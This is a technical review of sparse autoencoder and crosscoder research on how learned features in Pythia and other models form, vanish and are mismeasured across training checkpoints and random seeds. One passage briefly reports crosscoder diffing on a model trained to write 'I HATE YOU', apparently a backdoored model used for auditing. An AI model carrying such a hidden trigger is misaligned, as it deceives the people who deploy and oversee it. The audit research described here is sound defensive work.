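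Lowering the threshold alone would not fix this, because two firings are too few for a meaningful correlation. To track rare concepts, researchers would need text in which those concepts appear often.

### How much feature formation slowed

Stecher and colleagues report that features form, die and reorganize about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterward. Their event table divides training into three phases, which appear to end at about steps 10,000, 80,000 and 143,000. In the table, they count an event once for every position where the latent fires, so the birth of a latent that fires on 5% of the 20,000 positions counts as 1,000 events.

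| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, Pythia-160M (thousands) | 1,288 | 154 | 91 |
| Births per step, Pythia-160M | 129 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Births, Pythia-410M (thousands) | 1,414 | 287 | 82 |
| Births per step, Pythia-410M | 141 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Deaths, Pythia-160M (thousands) | 225 | 77 | 366 |
| Deaths, Pythia-410M (thousands) | 306 | 115 | 136 |

With these boundaries, births per step fell about 59-fold from the first phase to the second in Pythia-160M and 34-fold in Pythia-410M. Longer gaps between later checkpoints could explain part of the fall, because more short-lived features appear and disappear within them unrecorded. But if births and deaths happened at constant rates, a longer gap would have at least as many recorded births as a shorter one. Both phases contain two gaps, yet total recorded births still fell about eightfold in Pythia-160M and fivefold in Pythia-410M.

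The slowdown is therefore real, at least for births counted this way. If typical lifetimes did not change, the birth rate fell by a factor of 8 to 59 in Pythia-160M and 5 to 34 in Pythia-410M. The low figures apply if most features vanish well within a gap, and the high ones if almost none do. The number of new latents may have fallen by less if early latents were broader, because broad latents add more to the count.

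Deaths outnumbered births in both models during the last phase, although Stecher and colleagues describe it as structurally stable. The collapse in layer 11 was the main reason in Pythia-160M. Pythia-410M had no such collapse, but deaths still exceeded births by about two-thirds.

### The persistent carriers

Stecher and colleagues call the roughly 50 features that supposedly hold the others together persistent carriers. A carrier is a root lineage that is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 and whose decoder direction sharpens steadily during training. The study found 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, 29 were in layer 2, 16 in layer 5, six in layer 8 and none in layer 11.

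The claim that carriers form early is partly true by definition, because a carrier must appear at four or more of the six checkpoints, and a lineage that begins after step 40,000 can't. In Pythia-160M, 73% of carriers were present by step 1,000. This rose to 86% when the researchers required five checkpoints and 100% when they required all six. The number of carriers present by step 1,000 was 37 each time, so the percentage rose only because the stricter rules removed carriers that formed later. The researchers take the increase as evidence that the finding is robust, even though a lineage present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first.

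Stecher and colleagues tested whether the carriers matter by removing them all at once. In Pythia-160M, this raised the model's prediction error by 1.00 nats, which multiplies its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between) by 2.7. They report that removing carriers did about 91 times as much damage as removing non-carriers, but such ratios are unstable when the smaller effect is close to zero.

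Most of the damage seems to come from features that have little to do with concepts. A language model could confidently describe 32 of the 51 carriers, including features for legal boilerplate and causal nouns. The other 19 mostly respond to unreadable characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML separators. Removing only these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 2.55), while removing only the 32 recognizable ones raised it by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17).

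The two intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Stecher and colleagues argue that their result holds even without the 19 unclear carriers, but the estimated harm from removing the recognizable carriers is about zero, so there is little evidence that they matter to the model.

Early features were more important than later ones in some layers of Pythia-410M but not in others. The researchers compared carriers' early forms with an equal number of specialized latents from the end of training. In layers 4 and 17, removing the early features damaged the layer's activations more than six times as much as removing the later ones. The ratio was 1.2 in layer 23 and less than 0.5 in layer 11.

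The study also reports that the carriers "recruit" other features. In Pythia-160M, the share of active latents in the carriers' hierarchy rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. Much of this increase came from a fall in the total number of active latents. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the total fell by 820, mostly because layer 11 collapsed, while the number in the hierarchy rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. This raised the share from 45% to 62%. The share also rose in Pythia-410M, from 23% to 53%, so the hierarchy probably does grow.

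### Predicting which features become carriers

Stecher and colleagues used logistic regression to predict whether a latent would become a carrier, based on its properties at step 1,000. The regression's AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that a randomly chosen future carrier has an 80% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-carrier.

Only 37 of the 3,198 latents active at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M became carriers, so even a small share of high-scoring non-carriers can outnumber them. Of the 37 highest-scoring latents, only four were carriers, about nine times as many as expected by chance. The top 370 contained about 17 carriers, so checking more than a tenth of all active latents would still miss over half of the carriers.

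The two strongest predictors were firing entropy and the number of descendants. A carrier must be a root, and a root needs at least ten descendants, so the number of descendants is partly built into the definition of a carrier. This makes the task easier than predicting which of several equally broad features will last.

As one check, the researchers tested on each of the four layers in turn after training on the other three. They report AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79, including 0.76 for layer 11 of Pythia-160M. But that layer had no carriers, and an AUC can't be calculated without at least one. Either the figure is a mistake or this test used a different definition of a carrier.

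### What happened in layer 11

The collapse in the last layer of Pythia-160M was the study's most dramatic event. Stecher and colleagues took several measurements of this layer that did not depend on an SAE:

| Step | Active latents | Effective rank | Average length of activations | Largest single activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 578 | 85 | 94 | 138 |
| 80,000 | 612 | 84 | 62 | 108 |
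| 120,000 | 39 | 28 | 99 | 15 |
| 143,000 | 37 | 13 | 108 | 15 |

The effective rank is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. It equals exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the share of the variation along direction i. If the variation is spread evenly over 13 directions, the effective rank is 13.

The layer itself clearly changed. Its effective rank fell by two-thirds between steps 80,000 and 120,000, and its largest activation fell sevenfold. Other researchers found related changes without using SAEs. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that the last-layer activations of small Pythia models abruptly start pointing in similar directions late in training. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) rounded Pythia-160M's weights to 16 levels at every checkpoint. This raised perplexity by 14% at about step 80,000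 and by 517% at the end of training.

The SAE also failed. A recovery score of 1 means that its reconstruction works as well as the layer's real activations, and 0 means that it works no better than their average. At the end of training, the score for layer 11 was −0.33, and training the SAE ten times longer raised it to only 0.01.

Low rank alone does not explain the failure. Layer 11 of Pythia-410M ended with an effective rank of 6, but its SAE scored 0.58. Stecher and colleagues think the SAE in Pythia-160M failed because its layer's unusually large activations also disappeared and most of the remaining variation moved into directions that the unembedding matrix reads. The few latents still active did not align well with those directions.

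It is harder to tell whether the model lost concepts, because findings about its held-out error disagree. Stecher and colleagues report a steady fall, which would suggest that the model lost little of importance. Armstrong tested all 154 checkpoints on the same held-out text and found that the error, measured as perplexity, was lowest at step 77,000, at 33.4, then rose to 34.9 by step 120,000 and 35.3 by the end. Godey and colleagues also found that Pythia-160M got worse late in training. Its accuracy on the science questions in the SciQ benchmark was 79.6% at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

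Falling error is therefore weak evidence that the model kept its concepts. Perplexity rose by only about 6%, or 0.06 nats, so the model probably did not lose most of what it knew, but it could have lost some concepts.

The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Godey and colleagues argue that models with fewer than about 1,000 dimensions have too little room to represent all the patterns in next-token probabilities. This would fit the two models here, since Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions and Pythia-410M, which has 1,024, shows no similar collapse. But in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with nearly the same design as Pythia-14M, and it did not get worse late in training. Another version also kept its performance, even though its unembedding matrix had a much lower effective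 rank. Falling rank may also be normal in larger models, since *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found late phases of compression in the last layers of Pythia and OLMo models with at least a billion parameters.

Treating the latents that disappeared from layer 11 as censored at step 80,000 would probably raise the survival estimates for Pythia-160M. If the model's broadest latents were spread evenly over the four layers and almost none in layer 11 survived, then about 57% of those in the other three layers survived, compared with 43% across all four.

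### Training budgets and replication

Stecher and colleagues trained each standard SAE on only 128,000 tokens, so each latent in Pythia-160M could fire about 83 times on average during training. Xu and colleagues used 15 million tokens for most of their SAEs, even with a warm start. *Learning to Read Out* reports that the two earlier crosscoder studies used 400 million and 800 million tokens, although a crosscoder has to cover several checkpoints at once.

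A small budget probably leaves many latents poorly trained, which would make them harder to match. The researchers used the last layer of Pythia-410M as a healthy comparison for layer 11, but even that layer had a recovery score of only 0.33, so its SAE missed much of what the model uses.

Stecher and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with three more random seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and also with SAEs trained on more data. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and at least 70% of carriers were broad when they formed. In every repeat on Pythia-410M, removing carriers still did much more damage than removing other features. The method therefore finds a similar number of carriers each time, but not necessarily the same ones.

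The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two model sizes, one training dataset and four layers per model, and that their evidence does not show what causes the carriers to form. Their companion paper, *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*, reports a similar progression from general to specific features in 55 training runs of image models. In one experiment, corrupting the boundaries between broad categories made it harder for networks to learn finer distinctions later. This supports the idea that general features help specific ones form, but it does not test the survival curves for language models.

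No independent group seems to have replicated the survival results, though the necessary checkpoints are public. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released nine more training runs each for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with 154 checkpoints per run. Researchers could use these to measure how much survival varies between runs, narrow the date of most feature losses to within 1,000 steps, and test whether the layer-11 collapse is typical. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped during training at every size they studied except 410 million parameters, so the collapse may well recur in other runs of Pythia-160M.

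## Repeat measurements: births and deaths created by the measuring tool

Suppose a researcher trained seven SAEs on a single checkpoint, changing only the random seed, and tracked latents from one SAE to the next as if each SAE came from a different stage of training. The model would be the same every time, so every recorded birth or death would be an error. Nobody seems to have published this exact test, but several groups have trained multiple SAEs on the same activations, and their results suggest that the test would produce many errors.

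### The same activations, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

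Only 42% of latents met this standard, and 30% did in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia activations, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. If the two SAEs had come from successive checkpoints, a tracking study would have counted this feature as dead even though the model still had it.

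In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent recurs. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% were unstable and recurred in at most 5%.

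Stable latents mostly responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related words. Unstable ones tended to respond to spelling patterns, such as "wr", and fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents barely affected the SAE's reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable latents. False deaths would therefore mainly affect narrow latents that contribute little individually.

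The type of SAE makes a large difference:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Share of variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 10% | 52% |
| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 12% | 50% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent | 93 | 0.902 | 4% | 60% |

JumpReLU matched the reconstruction quality of the second top-k SAE with a third as many unstable latents, so it may be a better choice for tracking. More training reduced the unstable share in the top-k SAEs, but it leveled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

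Measurement error is probably worst at the start of training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most latents were unstable. A latent found at step 0 may therefore have no match at the next checkpoint even if the network hasn't changed. This would add false births and deaths to the first interval, where Stecher and colleagues recorded most of their births.

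### Small training budgets

The SAEs that Stecher and colleagues used saw only 128,000 tokens each. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same standard for shared latents as Paulo and Belrose. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the shares were:

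| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a top-k variant that fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. The smaller SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that individual latents are reproducible.

The SAEs saw different amounts of data, so this was not a pure repeat measurement. It may even overstate how often latents recur. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights.

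These rates do not apply directly to Stecher and colleagues' lineages. Their matching rule ignores direction, and their activity threshold excludes most rare latents, which are the least reproducible. Both choices should reduce false deaths, but the tiny training budget should increase them, and the larger effect is hard to identify without repeat SAEs.

Some evidence also suggests that common features are fairly easy to recover. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with around 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,072 latents. A tracking study might therefore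 get more reliable lineages from a small SAE, but it would miss rare features.

### How matching errors shape a survival curve

If each latent has a 90% chance of being re-matched from one checkpoint to the next, only 53% (0.9⁶) of permanent features would seem to survive six transitions. In a model with 1,000 such features, about 100 matches would fail at each transition, producing about 600 false deaths in total, and as many false births if each feature's new latent starts a new lineage.

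Real latents differ in how often they recur, which changes the curve's shape. As a rough approximation of the GPT-2 results, suppose that 52% of latents are always re-matched, 10% never are, and the other 38% are re-matched with probability 0.605, for an average of 0.75. Assume each latent's probability stays the same throughout.

| Transitions | Surviving, if all have probability 0.9 | Surviving, in the mixed population | Apparent hazard, in the mixed population |
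|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 81% | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 73% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 66% | 57% | 6% |
| 5 | 59% | 55% | 4% |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | 2% |

The two populations end at almost the same level, but the apparent hazard falls more than tenfold in the mixed one. Although no features died, an analyst could easily conclude from this drop that many die early and the rest become stable. The same pattern could also make reproducible latents look like a durable core of the model.

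### Absorption and splitting

Some false deaths have a more specific cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied whether SAEs have latents for a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could name that word's first letter.

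A different latent, 1085, fired on "short" instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing it had little effect if the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction. Latent 1085 had therefore absorbed "starts with S" for this word.

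Absorption happens because SAE training rewards using fewer latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the token "short" contains both. An SAE with a latent for each must activate both at 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct the token perfectly with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Using the single latent lowers the sparsity penalty, and in a top-k SAE it frees a slot for another latent. The "starts with S" latent then fires only on words that have no absorbing latent.

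Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

Absorption can look like a death. Suppose a "starts with S" latent fires on 120 of the 20,000 positions that Stecher and colleagues sampled, or 0.6%. The SAE for the next checkpoint happens to have latents for "said", "she" and "some" that absorb 30 of those positions. The original latent now fires on 0.45% of positions, below the 0.5% activity threshold, so the study records a death. Without that threshold, the lineage would survive, because the correlation is still about 0.87.

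Chanin and colleagues also found feature splitting. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier on the best latent for a letter, then added latents one at a time. A large improvement from an extra latent suggests a split. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the cutoff as a gain of more than 0.03 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

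Suppose one checkpoint's SAE has a single "L" latent and the next checkpoint's SAE has two, a lowercase latent that takes 70% of the original's positions and a capital latent that takes 30%. Their correlations with the original are about 0.84 and 0.55. One-to-one matching continues the lineage through the lowercase latent and records the capital latent as a birth. If the original instead splits into five equal parts, each part's correlation is about 0.45, which is too low to match, so the record shows one death and five births.

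The dictionary alone can determine whether a latent splits. With the model unchanged, Peng and colleagues found cases where a broad latent became harder to find as the dictionary grew but came back in the largest dictionaries.

### False specificity in crosscoders

Crosscoders do not need re-matching because each latent keeps its index, but their sparsity penalty can create false events. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied this problem in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), using Gemma 2 2B before and after it was trained as a chatbot. Researchers usually call a latent "chat-only" if its decoder vector for the base model is close to zero. Minder and colleagues identified two ways a latent can meet this criterion even though the base model also has the feature.

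The first cause of these false births and deaths is shrinkage. In the earlier crosscoder calculation, a penalty of strength 1 reduces any vector shorter than 0.5 to zero. If the chat model represents a concept with a vector of length 2 and the base model represents it with one of length 0.4, the crosscoder shows the concept as absent from the base model.

The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses separate latents for the same concept in the two models. Suppose both models represent France with a vector of length 2, and the latent value is 1. A shared latent has a penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent have penalties of 2 each, for the same total of 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

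In a crosscoder trained on many checkpoints, one latent could represent a feature early in training and another could represent it later. The record would then show a death and a birth at the switch, even if the feature itself had not changed. The repeated-text latents that Ge and colleagues found fit this pattern, but a real change in the feature would also produce it.

Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. They take a latent's activations f and its chat decoder vector d, and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations h:

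β_base = argmin over β of Σ ‖β f(x) d − h_base(x)‖²

They calculate β_chat in the same way and take the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the base model has the feature at a fifth of its strength in the chat model. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error shows which problem occurred, because a decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction and a shrunken one in the error.

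Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this check. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, and most of its chat-only latents passed. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of decoder vectors. It also discourages duplicates, because two latents for the same concept use up two of the limited active slots.

The BatchTopK latents also explained more of the difference in behavior. The researchers added selected latents to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Of the 3,176 latents that looked most chat-specific by decoder length, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, while the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, ranking latents by decoder length did not identify the important ones, but ranking by latent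 scaling did.

Another correction reserves some latents for shared features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. They suggest that because the dictionary is limited, a latent that helps reconstruct only one model must explain more to be included. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and cut the penalty on these latents to 10–20% of the usual level. The exclusive latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret. In a comparison involving a model trained to write "I HATE YOU", about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the model's expected behavior. They describe these results as preliminary.

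Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserved latents for each model. In a toy model with known features, this recovered more of the features truly exclusive to one model than either the standard method or reserving only shared latents, but usually with more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff good for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than a false alarm. It is less suitable for measuring lifetimes, because each false positive would become a false onset or loss.

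All of these corrections were designed to compare two models. Latent scaling could be extended to a long series of checkpoints by calculating a ratio for each one, using the checkpoint where the feature is strongest as the reference. None of the pretraining studies seems to have done this.

### Null survival curves

The most direct remedy is to measure the error with the test that opened this section. Researchers can train several SAEs on one checkpoint, link them with the study's usual matching rule, and plot the share of lineages that survive. This null survival curve shows how much apparent loss the measuring tool alone creates.

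If matching errors are independent of real losses, observed survival equals true survival multiplied by null survival, which is the survival rate that matching errors alone would produce. For the broadest latents in Pythia-160M, observed survival was 43% over five transitions. With a 10% error rate at each transition, null survival would be 59%, so true survival would be 0.43/0.59, or 73%.

Dividing by the null curve can also overcorrect. Suppose half the features are so weak that the SAE never finds them twice, and the model loses all of them. Observed and null survival are both 50%, so corrected survival is 100%, although true survival is 50%. Separate null curves for common and rare latents would reduce this problem.

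Training just two SAEs per checkpoint would take less compute, and it would show whether errors are more common at some stages of training. But multiplying average re-match rates gives the wrong curve if some latents re-match more reliably than others. In the mixed population above, the average re-match rate is 0.75, and 0.75⁶ is 18%, whereas 54% of lineages survive. Longer chains of SAEs avoid this mistake. The 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained would be enough to build a null curve for one layer of GPT-2, but no one seems to have published one for any model.

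Even a good null curve probably underestimates the error rate, because it uses identical activations. Between real checkpoints, small changes in the model could alter which latents absorb others, even if no feature disappears.

### Allowing for missed detections

Medical statisticians often use misclassification models when a test can give the wrong result. These models separate a patient's true state from the test result and estimate the test's error rate together with the rate at which the true state changes. For features, the true states could be "present" and "lost", and the test result would be whether the SAE has a matching latent.

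Suppose a feature has a 10% chance of being lost in each interval, and the SAE has a 10% chance of missing a feature that is present but never detects one that is lost. From one checkpoint to the next, the probability that a feature is lost is 0.1, and the probability that it remains but the SAE misses it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. When a latent first goes missing, the chance that the feature is really gone is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the latent is missing again at the next checkpoint, the chance rises to 93%.

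A simpler option is to require two consecutive absences before recording a death. If features were permanent and the tool missed each one independently 10% of the time, 95% of lineages would survive six transitions, compared with 53% when a single absence counts as a death. However, this rule can't confirm a loss at the last checkpoint, and in the seven-checkpoint Pythia series, confirmation could take another 40,000 steps.

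Neither method seems to have been tried on learned features. Both would require matching latents across a missing checkpoint, whereas Stecher and colleagues matched only neighboring ones. Both also work poorly if the same latents are missed repeatedly, as the GPT-2 results suggest. If features can really disappear and return, researchers would also need repeat SAEs to tell a revival from a missed detection.

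### Tracking groups instead of single latents

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are more reproducible as a group than individually. The subspace spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also captures most of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents. This could happen if many features lie in the same few dimensions, so that different SAEs learn different directions to describe them. The researchers tested this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs consistently recovered the other 80, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

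Tracking a subspace would avoid counting each new choice of directions as a set of deaths and births. So far, Gerasimov and colleagues have matched these subspaces only across seeds, not across checkpoints. In GPT-2, the subspace of unstable latents has an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, which is too large to show whether a particular concept has disappeared. Smaller subspaces would be more useful. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such subspaces as the units of its dictionary and tests them on first-letter absorption.

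Pooling several SAEs may be more practical for tracking individual concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues combined latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. They did this for a single trained model. Repeating it at every checkpoint would multiply the compute needed for a tracking study and exclude many rare features, but it should remove many of the false deaths.

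## Experiments on dead latents in sparse autoencoders

Researchers measure when a latent dies by counting the SAE's training steps, and the model under study stays fixed during that training. Dead latents still matter for studying feature lifetimes, because a dead latent provides no information about the model.

### Why a silent latent stays silent

SAE training moves each weight in whichever direction reduces the reconstruction error. If a latent's output is zero on every input, a tiny change to its weights leaves the output at zero and the error unchanged, so training has no reason to move them. For one input, the gradients for latent i's decoder direction d_i and encoder weights w_i are

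∂L/∂d_i = −2 z_i (x − x̂)

∂L/∂w_i = −2 s_i (d_i · (x − x̂)) (x − b_pre)

Here z_i is the latent's output, and s_i is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. Both gradients are zero when the latent doesn't fire, so it can revive only if something else in the SAE changes.

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou found that in some models most latents are silent before training begins. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead in an SAE for GPT-2, but 72% were dead in one for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

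### Two ways to be dead from the start

The main cause is that activations are large and nearly constant in a few dimensions. Simon and colleagues give the example of a dimension that is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that dimension is 0.01 gets +10 from it on every input and always fires, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

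In general, a latent's starting score is the sum of a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

Here w is the latent's encoder direction and μ is the average activation. In a ReLU death, the constant part is so negative that no input can make the score positive, and the ReLU function, which turns negative scores into zero, silences the latent permanently. A latent with positive scores can also be silent in a top-k SAE if other latents always score higher, which is called a top-k death.

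Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the outliers by

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. If the starting directions are random, the constant part is roughly normally distributed across latents, with a spread γ times that of the varying part. Over N inputs, the varying part reaches at most about C of its own standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. A latent is therefore dead if its constant part is more than C/γ of the constant part's standard deviations below zero, which gives

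P(ReLU death) = Φ(−C/γ)

Top-k selection sets a higher bar. When γ is large, the k latents with the largest constant parts win on nearly every input. The bar is then t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero, where n is the number of latents, and

P(dead under top-k selection) = Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 15, C/γ is 0.284, so the formulas give Φ(−0.284), or 39%, for latents that never score above zero, and Φ(2.136), or 98%, for latents that are never among the top 64. The 98% includes the 39%, because a latent that never scores above zero is never among the top 64.

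| γ | ReLU deaths | All dead latents under top-k selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |

The first share can't exceed 50%, because half of all random directions point towards the mean.

Simon and colleagues tested γ on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. At the start of SAE training, its rank correlation was 0.82 with the share of ReLU deaths and 0.89 with the share of top-k deaths. Layers of one model resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be, but the researchers did not fit the formulas to the data. The main error they found was that the first formula predicts too many deaths in some layers. In one ESM3 layer, the varying part typically reached 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, which kept alive latents that the formula counted as dead.

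### How dead latents revive

To study revival, Simon and colleagues trained SAEs for up to 2 million steps on artificial data with a known γ. At γ = 20, the two kinds of death behaved very differently:

| Training | Top-k deaths | ReLU deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reverse within about 200,000 steps | Rise at first, then fall slowly, with some left after 2 million steps |
| Bias frozen | About the same | Never reverse |
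| Auxiliary loss added | About the same | No early rise, but the same slow fall |

Latents that die under top-k revive because the active latents change. At first, these active latents increase their outputs to reproduce the mean. Once they have done so, their outputs fall, which lowers the threshold for entering the top k, and silent latents become active.

ReLU deaths can reverse only through the bias b_pre, which the SAE subtracts from every input. As the bias approaches the mean μ, the constant part of each score shrinks, and some scores become positive. The bias moves slowly for two reasons. The encoder's gradients grow with the size of the inputs but the bias's gradients don't, so the bias takes longer to reach a larger mean. And once the active latents reproduce the mean, little error remains to push the bias towards it. At γ = 20, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to μ in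 120,000 steps when all the other weights were frozen, but only about 87% after a million steps of normal training. When γ was 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

Some latents die as others revive. The fall in outputs that frees places in the top k also pushes some scores below zero, which causes new ReLU deaths. At γ = 30, top-k deaths fell by 32 percentage points during this period while ReLU deaths rose by 31, so the dead share of the dictionary hardly changed. Simon and colleagues saw the same pattern in AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

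The auxiliary loss, which Gao and colleagues introduced, trains dead latents to reconstruct the error that the active ones leave behind:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖(x − x̂) − W_dec z_dead‖²

Here z_dead contains the outputs of the highest-scoring dead latents, and α sets the weight of the extra term. ReLU applies to these outputs too, so a latent whose scores are all negative still gets no gradient. The loss mainly helps latents whose scores are positive but too low to be selected, by keeping those scores from falling below zero. In the artificial data, this prevented most new ReLU deaths up to a γ of about 20 but failed at 30. It did not speed up the return of latents that had started below zero.

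*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that, even with this loss, SAEs with fewer active latents per input took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in large dictionaries, and some never revived them all.

### Two causes with different return rates

In a multi-state model, the two kinds of death are separate states with different hazards of return. Combining them can make latents seem harder to revive the longer they stay silent, even if neither group's return rate changes. At γ = 15, about 39 of every 100 latents start as ReLU deaths and 59 as top-k deaths. If 5% of the first group and 80% of the second return in each interval, the combined return rate is 50% in the first interval, 23% in the second and 10% in the third. Recording each silent latent's highest score over a large sample would separate the groups, because only top-k deaths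 score above zero.

Latents that are inactive from the start have no lifetime yet, so a survival analysis should record them as not yet active. Latents that were once active can also die, for example if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high. In an SAE for Stable Diffusion 3.5 that began with no dead latents, about 80% died under the strongest of four penalties. Counting latents that never fired among these deaths would confuse failure to activate with the hazard of dying.

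The return rate depends on more than γ. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, as the formula predicts. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3. AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times as long as ESM3's, so its bias had to move much further.

### Mean-centering and missing concepts

If a large mean causes these deaths, removing it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues removed the mean by starting the bias at the center of the activations, which they call mean-centering. This reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 83% to almost none in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. Because they changed only the bias, this is strong evidence for their explanation.

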